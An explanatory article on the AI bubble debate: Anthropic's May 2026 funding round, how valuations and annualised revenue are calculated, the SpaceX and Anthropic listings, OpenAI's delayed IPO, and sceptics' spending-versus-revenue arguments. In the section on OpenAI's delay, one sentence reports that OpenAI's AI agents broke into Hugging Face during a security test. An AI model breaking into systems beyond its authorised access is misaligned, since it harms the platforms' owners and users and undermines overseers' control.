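# AI bubble worries and the 2026 race to the stock market after Anthropic's $965 billion funding round

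## Anthropic's May 2026 funding round and why it raised talk of a bubble

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence (AI) company founded in 2021 by former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It makes Claude, a family of AI models that people use as a chatbot and businesses use to write software and do office work. On 28 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion from investors, at a price that valued the whole company at $965 billion. Some news reports of the deal mentioned fears of an AI bubble, in which the prices of AI companies rise well above what their future earnings can reasonably support and then fall.

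The timing mattered because three very large AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, were preparing to go public at once. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had merged with his AI firm xAI in February. SpaceX listed in June and Anthropic in November, while OpenAI ruled out listing in 2026. In May Anthropic had not yet published accounts, so outsiders had little information for checking the price.

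### The terms of the round

Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the round (Anthropic, 2026). The $965 billion is a post-money valuation, which includes the $65 billion raised, so the investors valued the company at $900 billion before the new money. Anthropic said that its annualised revenue, a measure of its current pace of sales, had passed $47 billion earlier in May.

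Large cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of the $65 billion, including $5 billion from Amazon. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Raises at $965 Billion Valuation, Eclipsing OpenAI* (2026), Google put in several billion dollars under an earlier commitment, and each of the four lead firms put in more than $2 billion. The chipmakers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also bought shares. Several of these investors do business with Anthropic (Amazon is its main cloud provider), and a supplier can afford to pay more for shares than a pension fund can, because part of the money comes back as orders. The four lead firms had no such reason to overpay, so the suppliers' involvement is a reason for caution about the price but only weak evidence that it was too high.

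Anthropic (2026) had raised $30 billion in February at a post-money valuation of $380 billion. Its $965 billion valuation 15 weeks later was about two and a half times as high. OpenAI (2026) had closed its own round on 31 March at $852 billion post-money, with $122 billion of what it called "committed capital". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that Amazon's share was $50 billion, of which $35 billion depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone.

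Some reports that week gave other valuations. Semafor put OpenAI's last valuation at $730 billion, and *Anthropic nears trillion-dollar valuation after massive $65 billion funding round* (2026), in the Lebanese newspaper Annahar, put Anthropic's February valuation at $350 billion. Each figure equals the company's post-money valuation minus the new money raised, so both are probably pre-money valuations. Mixing the two kinds of valuation is misleading. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was $113 billion when both valuations are post-money, but it looks like $235 billion if only Anthropic's includes the new money.

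### How a few buyers set a private price

Suppose a company has 90 shares and one fund agrees to pay $100 for 10 new ones. At $10 a share, the resulting 100 shares give the company a post-money valuation of $1,000. The fund is paying only $100, and nobody has offered $10 for any of the other 90 shares. People who think the company is worth $500 can do little except decline to invest.

The Anthropic round worked the same way on a larger scale. Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a page on a private-share marketplace, lists about 101 million shares sold in May at $589.01 each, up from $259.14 in February. Dividing the $965 billion valuation by $589.01 gives about 1.64 billion shares, so the price used to value the whole company came from the sale of roughly 6% of it.

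Forge also lists 163 million shares in the same round at far lower prices, $20.93 and $50.48. Those shares account for only $5.5 billion of the $65 billion. The same two prices appear in Forge's records of rounds in 2024 and 2025, so these are probably older investments that converted into shares on terms agreed earlier, though Forge does not explain them. Averaged over every share in the May round, investors paid about $246 per share, less than half the price used for the headline valuation. A valuation normally uses the latest price that new investors agree to, so the $965 billion is calculated from that one price and is not a sum that anyone paid.

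According to Forge, the new investors also got a "liquidation preference" of one times their money, which means that if someone buys the company or it winds up, they can take back what they put in before ordinary shareholders get anything. In the small example, if a buyer later pays $300 for the company, the fund takes its $100 first and the other 90 shares split the remaining $200. They get $2.22 each, although the valuation had counted each of them at $10. Because a protected share is worth somewhat more than an ordinary one, multiplying its price by the total number of shares overstates the company's value. For a fast-growing company the overstatement is probably small, because the protection only pays in a bad outcome.

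An initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, changes most of this. In the United States, the company first files an S-1, a registration document covering its accounts and risks, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. Banks then collect orders from investors and agree on an offer price with the company. Once trading starts on an exchange, the price moves with every trade. Sceptics can take part too, by selling shares they own or have borrowed. The special protection normally ends as well, because preferred shares convert into ordinary ones.

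On 1 June, four days after announcing the round, Anthropic (2026) sent the SEC a confidential draft registration statement for a stock offering and said it had not set the price or number of shares. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. Anthropic left the price range blank on the front page and disclosed that the shares had never had a public market. The SEC does not vouch for the price of an offering or the accuracy of the registration statement.

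### What $47 billion of annualised revenue measures

Annualised revenue, which companies often call "run-rate revenue", is a recent period's sales scaled up to a year. No accounting standard defines it. Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews got Anthropic's formula from an unnamed person familiar with the matter, and Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quotes it. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, then adds 12 times one month's subscription revenue. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, gives the same definition.

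A firm that bills $10 for usage in four weeks and $5 a month for subscriptions has annualised revenue of $130 plus $60, or $190. It may have earned only $50 over the past year if it has been growing quickly, and it may never earn $190 in a year if its customers cut back next month.

Anthropic's annualised revenue figure of $47 billion, or about $3.9 billion a month, accurately described its pace. Its revenue from April to June was $11.555 billion, or just under $3.9 billion a month, according to Sacra, a research firm that compiled the figures from the S-1. Its revenue for all of 2025 was only $4.585 billion. The May valuation was therefore about 21 times annualised revenue and about 210 times the last full year's revenue. Both are price-to-sales multiples, so quoting one means little without saying which revenue it uses.

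Press coverage blurred the difference between annualized and actual revenue. Roytburg (2026), in the Fortune article *What's rarer than a unicorn?*, described the $47 billion as up from a reported $7 billion in calendar 2025. This compares an annualized figure based on one month with revenue for a full year, and the $7 billion turned out to be too high.

The measure also leaves out costs, and it projects one-off spending over a full year. Willison (2026) repeated an anonymous story from the news site Axios about a company that spent half a billion dollars in a month because it had forgotten to limit its employees' use of Claude. If that happened and the whole bill fell within a 28-day window, it would have added $6.5 billion to Anthropic's annualised revenue. The story is weak evidence about Anthropic, but the calculation shows how much one customer's unusual month could change the figure.

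Comparisons with OpenAI must also account for how each company counts revenue. Anthropic counts revenue before paying the partners that run its models, while OpenAI counts what remains after such payments, according to Evans (2026), a technology analyst's newsletter. If a customer pays $100 and a partner keeps $20, Anthropic's method gives $100 and OpenAI's gives $80. The table uses each company's own figures, with OpenAI's $2 billion a month multiplied by 12.

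| | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, March 2026 | Anthropic, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New money | $30 billion | $122 billion | $65 billion |
| Pre-money valuation | $350 billion | $730 billion | $900 billion |
| Post-money valuation | $380 billion | $852 billion | $965 billion |
| Annualised revenue | $14 billion | $24 billion | $47 billion |
| Post-money valuation divided by annualised revenue | 27 | 36 | 21 |

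The difference in counting explains some of the gap between the two companies, but it can't affect a comparison of Anthropic's own figures over time. On this measure Anthropic was cheaper in May than in February, because its pace of sales had grown faster than its valuation. This is evidence against the idea that investors were merely bidding up the same business, though it is weaker evidence if the sales don't last.

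### Where the bubble framing came from

The Dubai newspaper Gulf News used the phrase "AI bubble worries" in the full headline of *Backed by elite VCs, Anthropic races toward Wall Street*. The article was a wire story by Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press. The agency's own headline, *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (O'Brien, 2026), was about demand and did not mention a bubble. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the same text under nearly the same headline, so the emphasis on a bubble was apparently the choice of Gulf News' editors.

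They didn't invent it, since O'Brien had already written that Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX were all "still losing more money than they make, fueling concerns of an AI bubble". This was one sentence in a long story that also covered a lawsuit, the Pentagon and the Vatican. O'Brien gave no figures for the losses and quoted nobody who held the concern.

Other outlets covered the same announcement differently. Reuters' *Anthropic's valuation surges to $965 billion, surpassing OpenAI* (2026) focused on a "fierce battle" with OpenAI and the need for computing capacity. A second Fortune report (2026) mentioned the "skyrocketing valuations of the current AI boom" and discussed Anthropic's trouble keeping up with demand. Annahar described the round as fuelling a boom and gave a good deal of space to investors from the Gulf. The amounts and the valuation came from Anthropic, but the descriptions of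 a boom, a battle or a bubble were each newsroom's interpretation.

O'Brien's statement that Anthropic was "losing money" is easier to check. It was fair about the company's past but doubtful for the quarter then under way. The day before the announcement, Kwok reported in *Anthropic's turbo-growth is only half the AI story* that Anthropic expected an adjusted operating profit of $559 million for April to June, its first profitable quarter on that basis. The figure included the cost of training new models but excluded the shares that Anthropic pays its staff. Kwok also called it dangerous to infer that the demand would last. Hwang, who summarised the column for a Korean news site, added that further losses were likely for several years. Even Bernstein and Cummings (2026), who think the company's price looks like a bubble, accepted in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, after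 reading the S-1, that Anthropic seemed to have made an operating profit that quarter.

The inference from losses to a bubble is even weaker. A company that loses $10 this year but will earn $100 a year afterwards can be a bargain at $500, while one that earns $1 a year with no growth ahead is far too expensive at $500, even if it has never made a loss.

### Making the bubble claim testable

A bubble requires a price too high for the earnings people could reasonably expect, followed by a fall. A fall alone is weak evidence of a bubble, since shares also drop when interest rates rise or a rival releases a better product. The useful part of this test is stating in advance what earnings would justify the price.

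By a rough calculation, an investor who bought at the May valuation of $965 billion and wanted a return of 10% a year without dividends would need Anthropic to be worth about $1.55 trillion after five years. If its shares then traded at 25 times yearly profit, the company would have to earn about $62 billion a year, more than its annualised revenue in May. At 15 times profit, it would have to earn about $104 billion. Issuing new shares in the meantime would raise both profit figures. Whether someone has reason to call the May price a bubble depends on whether they find such profits plausible for 2031.

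Honest people will disagree about what Anthropic is worth, because the answer depends so heavily on growth. Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, joked that analysts who reach $1 trillion and analysts who reach $1.5 trillion probably differ only over whether the company grows by 3% or 3.5% a year forever. Taken literally, this exaggerates the effect of half a point of permanent growth. In the standard formula, value equals next year's cash flow divided by the difference between the required return and the growth rate. With a required return of 10%, the extra half point raises the value by about 8%. Differences in early growth can matter much more. Profits that grow by 35% a year for ten years end up 46% higher than profits that grow by 30%, and nobody in May 2026 could tell which of those rates to expect.

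The word "bubble" also covers several claims that need different evidence. One is that the shares cost too much. Ansari (2026) raises this possibility in *Why Anthropic's Public Debut Could Be a Reality Check*, written for the personal finance magazine Kiplinger: AI might transform the world and investors might still overpay for it. Testing this claim requires comparing profits with share prices.

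A different claim is that companies are building too much. Gary Gensler, a former head of the SEC, said in November that "it's already a bubble". Landymore (2026), in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*, reported that he was referring to spending on AI infrastructure, which some estimates put as high as $800 billion a year. The claim depends on whether customers fill the data centres and pay enough to cover their cost. In May, Anthropic at least was short of capacity at peak hours, which is evidence against overbuilding, but a shortage in one spring is weak evidence about data centres that will open years later.

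Overpricing and overbuilding can each occur without the other. Competition could keep AI companies' profits too low to justify their share prices even if every data centre were full. A glut of computing power could help Anthropic if its contracts let it pay the lower price.

Whether a fall in AI valuations would harm the wider economy depends on who owns the shares and who has borrowed. A venture fund's losses fall mostly on the fund and its clients, but if a company can't repay money it borrowed to build a data centre, its lenders lose too. In May 2026 professional investors, business partners and staff held most of the shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, but ownership was already broadening. OpenAI had raised over $3 billion from individuals through banks in its March round. It had also arranged for several exchange-traded funds to hold its shares, and anyone with a brokerage account can buy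 those funds.

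## How SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI moved towards the stock market

In late May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were commonly expected to list as early as the autumn. SpaceX listed first, on 12 June. Anthropic passed two reported target dates, in September and October, before listing in November. In September, OpenAI ruled out listing in 2026, and by 1 December it expected to list in the first half of 2027.

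The order matters because OpenAI could see how the market treated two other companies before it offered its own shares.

### From a confidential draft to the first trade

A company that wants to list in the US usually starts by sending the SEC a confidential draft of its S-1. The SEC's staff reply with questions, and the company revises the draft, often several times. If it changes its mind at this stage, it loses little because competitors never see its accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that they had filed drafts, but their announcements didn't commit them to a listing date.

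At this point, the company may already talk to large investors to find out whether they would buy shares and at roughly what valuation. Anthropic was reportedly holding such early meetings by August (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI CFO Sarah Frier Tells Employees Not To Worry About Anthropic's IPO*).

A company must publish its S-1 at least 15 days before it begins its roadshow, the formal presentations at which banks collect orders. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October, so its roadshow could not start before 10 November. A September listing would have required a public S-1 by around early September.

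After the roadshow, the banks sell the stock at the offer price to investors they pick from those who ordered it. If a company sells 10 shares at $10 and the first trade is at $12, the company receives $100, less the banks' fee, and those investors gain $20. If the first trade is at $8, the company receives the same amount and the investors lose $20. A rise on the first day therefore brings the company no extra money, although newspapers tend to report it as a success.

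### SpaceX's listing and what happened to its shares

SpaceX went public at $135 a share. The sale raised $75 billion and valued the company at $1.77 trillion, according to BNY's weekly market note *Momentum, valuations and the IPO test*, which described it as the largest IPO in history. New investors bought only about 4% of the company.

Later reports put the amount SpaceX raised above $75 billion. An AFP story in the Deccan Chronicle, *Shares of SpaceX Fall Below Price of Wall Street Debut* (2026), gave more than $85 billion, and Reuters later reported $85.7 billion. The difference is probably due to the banks' usual option to sell up to 15% more shares than planned, which would add up to about $11 billion to a $75 billion sale.

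The first trade, on 12 June, was 11% above the offer price and valued SpaceX at $1.96 trillion, according to WTOP News' *SpaceX stock soars in debut and makes Elon Musk the first trillionaire* (2026). NBC Palm Springs' *Wall Street Milestone* (2026) recorded a high of $176 that afternoon and a close of about $161. At the close, investors who had bought at the $135 offer price had unrealised gains of about $14 billion. SpaceX might have raised some of that money itself by setting a higher offer price, though it is unclear whether it could have sold every share at $161.

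SpaceX's shares kept rising for a while, then fell sharply. On 15 July they traded below the offer price for the first time. By 16 July they were 40% below their peak, according to ABC News' *Why has SpaceX stock continued to fall?* (2026), which puts the peak near $220. The Straits Times' *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price* (2026) links the fall to profit-taking, doubts about the valuation, a possible rise in US interest rates and SpaceX's new debt. The company had just sold $25 billion of bonds to pay for AI and other infrastructure.

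They recovered by late October, then dropped again. The last two prices in the table come from EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Compared with the $135 offer price | Compared with the first day's close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June, first trade | $150 | +11% | – |
| 12 June, high | $176 | +30% | – |
| 12 June, close | about $161 | +19% | – |
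| 15 July | $134 | −1% | −17% |
| 28 October | $145.23 | +8% | −10% |
| 27 November | $127.44 | −6% | −21% |

At $127.44 a share, SpaceX was worth about $1.67 trillion, not counting any shares issued since June. How the listing turned out for investors depends on when they bought. After five and a half months, those who bought at the offer price had lost 6%, which is well within the normal movement of a single stock. Those who bought at the first day's close had lost 21%, and those who bought at the peak had lost around 40%. Small investors who can't get shares at the offer price have to buy after trading starts, so they are more likely to have the larger losses.

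According to BNY, the average IPO since 1980 has returned 5% in the 12 months after its first day of trading, and between −5% and +5% when the US central bank was raising interest rates. SpaceX's return so far is well below that, but individual IPOs vary so widely that the comparison doesn't show much.

### How far SpaceX counts as an AI company

SpaceX, which builds rockets and sells satellite internet, moved into AI when it merged with xAI in February. Soon after its listing, it agreed to pay $60 billion for Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, according to *Space X-aksjen falt på Wall Street* on the Norwegian technology site Digi.no. The price was four-fifths of the $75 billion SpaceX had just raised. Two days after the news, its shares closed down 3.6%, after falling about 10% at one point, even though the technology-heavy Nasdaq index rose 1.9%.

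SpaceX's share price reflects more than investors' views on AI, though. In July investors were also waiting for the company's first results since going public and for the 13th test flight of Starship, its largest rocket. Since then, a possible merger with Tesla, Musk's carmaker, has also influenced the price. The two companies still had not agreed terms on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026). Anthropic's shares are a much clearer measure of what investors think an AI developer is worth.

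### Anthropic's path from June to November

In August, more than two months after Anthropic filed confidentially, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that Anthropic might publish its S-1 within weeks and list as early as September, according to CNBC's sources. This was a rival's guess, but it matched other reports at the time. Both September and the October target reported later turned out to be too early.

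Delays of a month or two are common in first listings. The timing depends largely on the SEC's questions, and the company can also wait for a calmer week in the market or another quarter of accounts. The delay alone does not suggest weak demand. But Anthropic's shares were priced well below early hopes, and they were falling by 20 November, as Scripps News reported in *US stocks waver as tech sell-off continues and Anthropic falls* (2026).

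### OpenAI's reasons for waiting

OpenAI submitted its own confidential draft in June. At about the same time, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a Slack message to expect a listing "within the next year", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026). He wrote that "filing now gives us optionality" in case the company wanted to go sooner. OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027, which is later than the press and investors expected. That window still falls almost entirely within the year Altman gave staff, though the expected listing has moved from the early end of that range to the late end.

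On 25 June the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards going public in 2027, and that SpaceX's listing was a top consideration (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). SpaceX's shares had by then jumped and started to fall. Altman was also holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). That was about 17% above the valuation investors had paid in March.

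In August Friar told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if its business kept growing fast. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) relays CNBC's account of the meeting, at which Friar called the IPO "a milestone, another fundraise". She argued that the $122 billion OpenAI had raised in March allowed it to choose when to go public.

The argument that OpenAI had raised enough money to wait easily before listing was slightly overstated. More than a quarter of that money was a conditional $35 billion from Amazon, which OpenAI will receive only once it lists or reaches a technological milestone.

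Altman gave a different reason on 11 September, when he told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". He also ruled out going public in 2026. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) describes this as the first on-the-record confirmation. In July, OpenAI's own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. In the week of the interview, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of recklessness.

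Safety can't be the whole explanation, because the Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027 before the Hugging Face break-in. But Altman had raised the concern before September. In the June message to staff, he said that AI systems might start to build better AI systems, and that the faster this looked likely to go, "the more it could be advantageous to delay an IPO". He reasoned that the world might then change in surprising ways, and that a private company might be better placed to deal with it.

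OpenAI also had a plainer reason to keep its accounts private for longer. Its losses widened sharply in the second quarter, while Anthropic made a small operating profit and passed OpenAI in quarterly revenue for the first time. Kanchwala gives second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion for OpenAI and $11.5 billion for Anthropic. Some of that gap comes from different ways of counting revenue, but the difference in losses does not. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) puts OpenAI's operating losses at nearly 24 times Anthropic's. The ratio makes the gap look worse than it is, since almost any loss is a large multiple of a loss close to zero, but potential shareholders would certainly have made the comparison.

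OpenAI's accelerating sales give it a good reason to delay, even if it has nothing to hide. Revenue of $6.7 billion in a quarter is a pace of about $27 billion a year, but by August its annualised revenue had passed $40 billion. Accounts published in September would have shown mostly the slower pace, while those published in spring 2027 will show the faster one if it lasts.

Financial and safety reasons both favored delay, so the delay alone doesn't show which mattered more. Better evidence would be Altman refusing to list on safety grounds in a year when a listing looked very lucrative. The sequence of reports makes it likely that price and accounts mattered a good deal from the start, but it gives no reason to think that Altman was insincere about safety.

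### The private round OpenAI sought instead

Within days of the interview, news came out that OpenAI was seeking private funding. Investors had offered to value it at $1.2 trillion, but OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*. By the end of September, OpenAI wanted to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, not counting the new money, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026).

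On 4 November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a conference in California that the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027, according to Kitson (2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Two days later, OpenAI was reported to have raised $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

OpenAI has found the rest of the money harder to raise. It has cut its target to $20 billion at most and given investors more time to commit, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The report narrowed the expected listing date to the first half of 2027. This was not a new delay, as the headline implies, because Altman had ruled out 2026 in September and Brockman had said 2027 in November. Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding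 Round as Investors Balk* (2026) reports the same news, drawing on the Financial Times. One financial adviser told the newspaper that no wealthy client had shown interest, and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is 47% higher than its valuation in March, and more than the $1 trillion that Altman reportedly wanted in June. By that measure, OpenAI has benefited from waiting so far, but the price is based on only $11 billion of purchases, and public investors may not pay that much in 2027.

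### The case for listing early

AI developers need enormous sums for chips and data centres, and the stock market can supply more at once than private investors have. SpaceX raised at least $75 billion in one sale, and Anthropic raised more than $100 billion. OpenAI's March round was larger than either, but it relied on several very large business partners, and the autumn round suggests that such partners have limited money.

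An early listing also avoids some of the competition for buyers. BNY noted in June that record share sales were testing investors' appetite. Until then, people who wanted a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic had often bought shares in the large cloud companies that owned part of them. Once the AI companies sell their own shares to the public, some investors will switch, but a fund that already holds as much AI stock as it wants has less reason to buy shares in the next company to list. It is unclear how much money will be left for later sellers.

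The market could also fall before a company goes public. BNY found that 20% of big IPOs over the last 50 years came before a correction, a fall of 10% or more in a stock index. That is fairly reassuring, though it's hard to say whether 20% is high without knowing how often corrections follow ordinary months. A company that depends on selling shares can still reasonably worry about a one-in-five chance, since a correction might shut it out of the market for a year.

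People also argue that the first company to list sets the reference price. If the first of two similar AI companies trades at 20 times its revenue, buyers will question paying 30 times for the second. If the first trades at 40 times, the second can ask for more than it had planned. Going second can therefore help or hurt, depending on the price the first company gets, while the first has to sell without a reference price.

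According to Faisal, the Financial Times linked investors' caution about OpenAI to Anthropic's debut, which valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when early expectations had been $2 trillion. This may well explain why the last part of OpenAI's round is so hard to fill. It can't explain why OpenAI's valuation came down from $1.4 trillion, because OpenAI had already raised money at $1.25 trillion by 6 November, before Anthropic's roadshow could begin. Doubts about OpenAI itself, or about AI companies generally, must have contributed to the lower valuation.

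### The case for waiting

A listed company has to publish its accounts every quarter, but an AI company may spend money on a model months before earning any from it. If a company spends $10 billion training a model in the spring and starts selling it in the autumn, its spring results show a heavy loss, with no revenue from the model to offset it. A private company's investors would see the same loss, but no share price would drop the next morning, and employees who own shares wouldn't see their savings shrink. By July, a month after SpaceX listed, its first results had become a worry for shareholders.

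Publishing an S-1 also helps competitors. Customers, suppliers and rivals can read how much a company earns and what it has promised to pay. OpenAI will be able to study Anthropic's accounts for months before publishing its own, and see which figures investors complained about.

Altman told Fortune that OpenAI has to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". One example would be holding back a profitable model because it is dangerous. If such a decision costs public shareholders money, they can sell their shares at once and sometimes sue.

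Staying private protects OpenAI from some outside pressure, but less than it seems to. The company already has shareholders who have put in tens of billions of dollars and want a return. If it needs another $20 billion every few months, potential investors can pressure management as effectively as a falling share price can, and perhaps more so, because there are fewer of them and each one matters. A company can also go public and still limit outsiders' influence by giving its founders shares with extra votes. A listing lets investors react to the company's decisions every day through the share price, but their power over those decisions depends on the terms of the listing.

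### Whether the companies were racing

In June the three companies looked like they were racing to the stock market. Anthropic announced its filing on 1 June, OpenAI had announced its own by about 10 June, and SpaceX started trading on 12 June. PYMNTS, citing The Information, reported that investors increasingly thought OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to list at valuations of around $1 trillion each.

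The companies' later choices don't fit that view very well. A company may file confidentially because it wants to be able to move quickly, or because it hasn't decided whether to go public. OpenAI had started the paperwork and then chose to wait. Anthropic took almost five months to go from its draft to a public S-1, though if it was trying to beat OpenAI, it had no need to rush after 11 September, when Altman ruled out an OpenAI listing for the year.

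Friar told OpenAI's staff that "we are running our own race". That they needed reassuring suggests that people inside the company cared about the order of the listings. The remark doesn't show that the order was unimportant to OpenAI, because an executive whose company was about to come second would say the same thing either way.

The companies kept competing for money after OpenAI dropped out of the 2026 listings. In November, OpenAI was asking private investors for the rest of its $20 billion while Anthropic was selling more than $100 billion of shares that buyers could resell the next day.

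## The case that AI companies are priced for a bubble

While AI companies were looking for buyers, several economists and investors argued that the industry had spent far more than it could earn back in time. Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings, economists at Stanford University, made the most detailed case. They called AI a bubble in the New York Times in October 2025 and repeated the claim with larger numbers in September 2026.

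Many of these sceptics expect AI to be very useful, and mostly dispute when the profits will come and who will get them. Cummings told the news site Axios that AI would eventually bring "trillions of dollars of profits", but too late to justify the investment (Peck, 2026, *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*).

### The race between spending and revenue

Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, studied six "hyperscalers", companies that spend heavily on AI data centres: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. They estimate that since 2024 the six have spent about $1.2 trillion on AI and taken in $277 billion of revenue from it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

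1. The six companies have spent about $900 billion more on AI than they have taken in, and they plan to spend much more.
2. A large part of the money goes on chips, which earn revenue for only five or six years.
3. To get an adequate return in that time, the companies need their AI revenue to multiply almost at once.
4. Businesses take years to work out how to use a new technology, so revenue probably won't grow that fast.
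5. Investors have paid for fast profits and will lose patience when the profits don't arrive.

They conclude that AI shares are in a bubble, which will either pop or slowly deflate.

The case for a bubble depends heavily on the short life of the chips. Suppose a company spends $100 on chips that last five years, and its investors want a return of 10% a year. The chips have to bring in about $26 a year after running costs. If customers arrive two years late, the chips have to bring in about $49 a year in the three years they have left. With the same delay, chips that last eight years would have to bring in only about $28 a year. Higher interest rates matter less. If investors want 12% and customers arrive on time, the five-year chips have to bring in about $28 a year instead of $26.

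Bernstein and Cummings apply the same kind of calculation to the money already spent. They find that the six companies need $2.4 trillion of AI revenue over six years to break even, or $3.8 trillion to match the returns on their existing businesses. Next year they would need $520 billion to $850 billion, roughly three to four and a half times this year's amount. Both figures exceed the six-year averages of about $400 billion and $630 billion, so much of the revenue in their model apparently comes early, while the chips are new.

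Peck reported that the companies would have to triple or quadruple their AI revenue every year for a decade. That can't be right, since tripling ten times multiplies revenue by about 59,000. The economists say the companies need to grow that fast only in the coming year.

Planned spending makes the totals larger. Bernstein and Cummings expect the six companies to spend $5.7 trillion from 2026 to 2030, which would require $13.1 trillion to $18.7 trillion of AI revenue over ten years. Just to break even, the companies would need about as much AI revenue as all their businesses together earned in the past ten years. To show how slowly businesses can change, the economists cite electricity, which supplied 5% of mechanical power in 1900 and took another 30 years to reach 80%.

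Other analysts get similar results. In *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (2026), Bernstein and Cummings cite a comparison by Callum Williams of the Economist, in which the estimates cluster between $2.4 trillion and $3 trillion of new AI revenue a year by 2030. They describe this as five or six times what companies make now. That implies current AI revenue of $400 billion to $600 billion a year, at least twice what their September post implied (somewhat under $200 billion). Presumably the comparison counts more companies or more kinds of sales. The difference matters because a company that needs to grow fivefold by 2030 is in much less trouble than one that needs to triple by next year.

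Goldman Sachs also found that the hyperscalers' AI revenue was too low to break even on their spending, according to Peck, but the bank was more optimistic that they would eventually get a return.

The best reply is that AI revenue has sometimes grown this fast. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than quadrupled in about half a year, from $14 billion in February to more than $65 billion by the summer. Tripling in a year is therefore not absurd, but it is much harder from a larger base. Anthropic and OpenAI together had annualised revenue of about $105 billion in August. Even if all of it had gone to the six hyperscalers, it would have covered only about a fifth of the $520 billion needed next year.

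### What would prove Bernstein and Cummings wrong

The central claim fails if the six companies take in well over $520 billion from AI next year and keep growing, or if today's chips still earn good money in their eighth year.

The prediction about investors is harder to test because it has no date. Bernstein and Cummings acknowledge that in the year after the first New York Times article, the stock market rose 15% and the shares of AI companies rose more than 25%. Someone who sold because of their warning would have missed those gains. They accept that they may be wrong. In a conversation recorded on 12 November and published in Krugman (2026), *bubbel trubbel*, Bernstein said that "when I'm being disciplined, I describe it as probably a bubble".

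The argument is also about the hyperscalers, not directly about Anthropic or OpenAI, so it is better evidence of overbuilding than of overpriced shares in Anthropic. A glut of computing power might even help Anthropic. To show that AI developers are overpriced, the sceptics need further arguments about the developers themselves.

### Losses that Anthropic has since reversed, at least for a quarter

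Using leaked accounts, Bernstein and Cummings calculated on 5 October that Anthropic lost $1.76 for each dollar of revenue in 2025 and OpenAI lost $1.60. Relative to revenue, those losses were more than double Uber's in 2016 and more than five times Amazon's in 1999. The comparison counters a common defence of loss-making AI companies, that Amazon and Uber also lost money for years.

The figures for 2025 are still correct, but the broader claim that Anthropic was unprofitable was already out of date, because the company had made a small operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. Bernstein and Cummings accepted this later in October. The criticism still applies to OpenAI, whose losses were still widening.

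Loss per dollar of revenue is also a harsh measure for a company growing this quickly. If a company takes in $8 this year and spends $20 to serve customers who will pay it $30 next year, it loses $1.50 per dollar of revenue while making a good investment. The investment is good only if the $30 arrives, and the two sides disagree about whether it will. One profitable quarter makes the optimistic reading more plausible, though Anthropic could easily go back to losses when it trains its next models.

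### Prices that assume years of growth without a setback

Investors in a fast-growing company pay for profits many years away, so even a short pause in growth can cost them a lot. Profits that grow 35% a year for ten years end up about 20 times as high. If growth stops for two of those years, they end up only about 11 times as high. The company would still be a great success, but investors who paid a price that assumed the 20-fold increase would probably lose money.

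Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, thinks a setback is close. He argues that AI companies can't keep borrowing to pay for chips and data centres, especially as interest rates rise, and that everything else will collapse once the spending slows. On 29 September he wrote that, for the good of humanity, the market should crash far enough to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from listing. TechSpot's *"The Big Short" investor says he's rooting for a crash* (2026) also covered the remark. Burry said the two companies would consume and destroy trillions of dollars of capital.

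Burry had previously expected the fall in 2028. *迈克尔·伯里呼吁：股市应暴跌以阻止OpenAI和Anthropic IPO* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he now expects it within a year and has increased his bets against Nvidia, Palantir, Micron, Oracle and the Nasdaq 100 index. He profits from these short positions if prices fall and loses if they rise, so he has put money behind his opinion, but he also gains if he persuades other people to sell.

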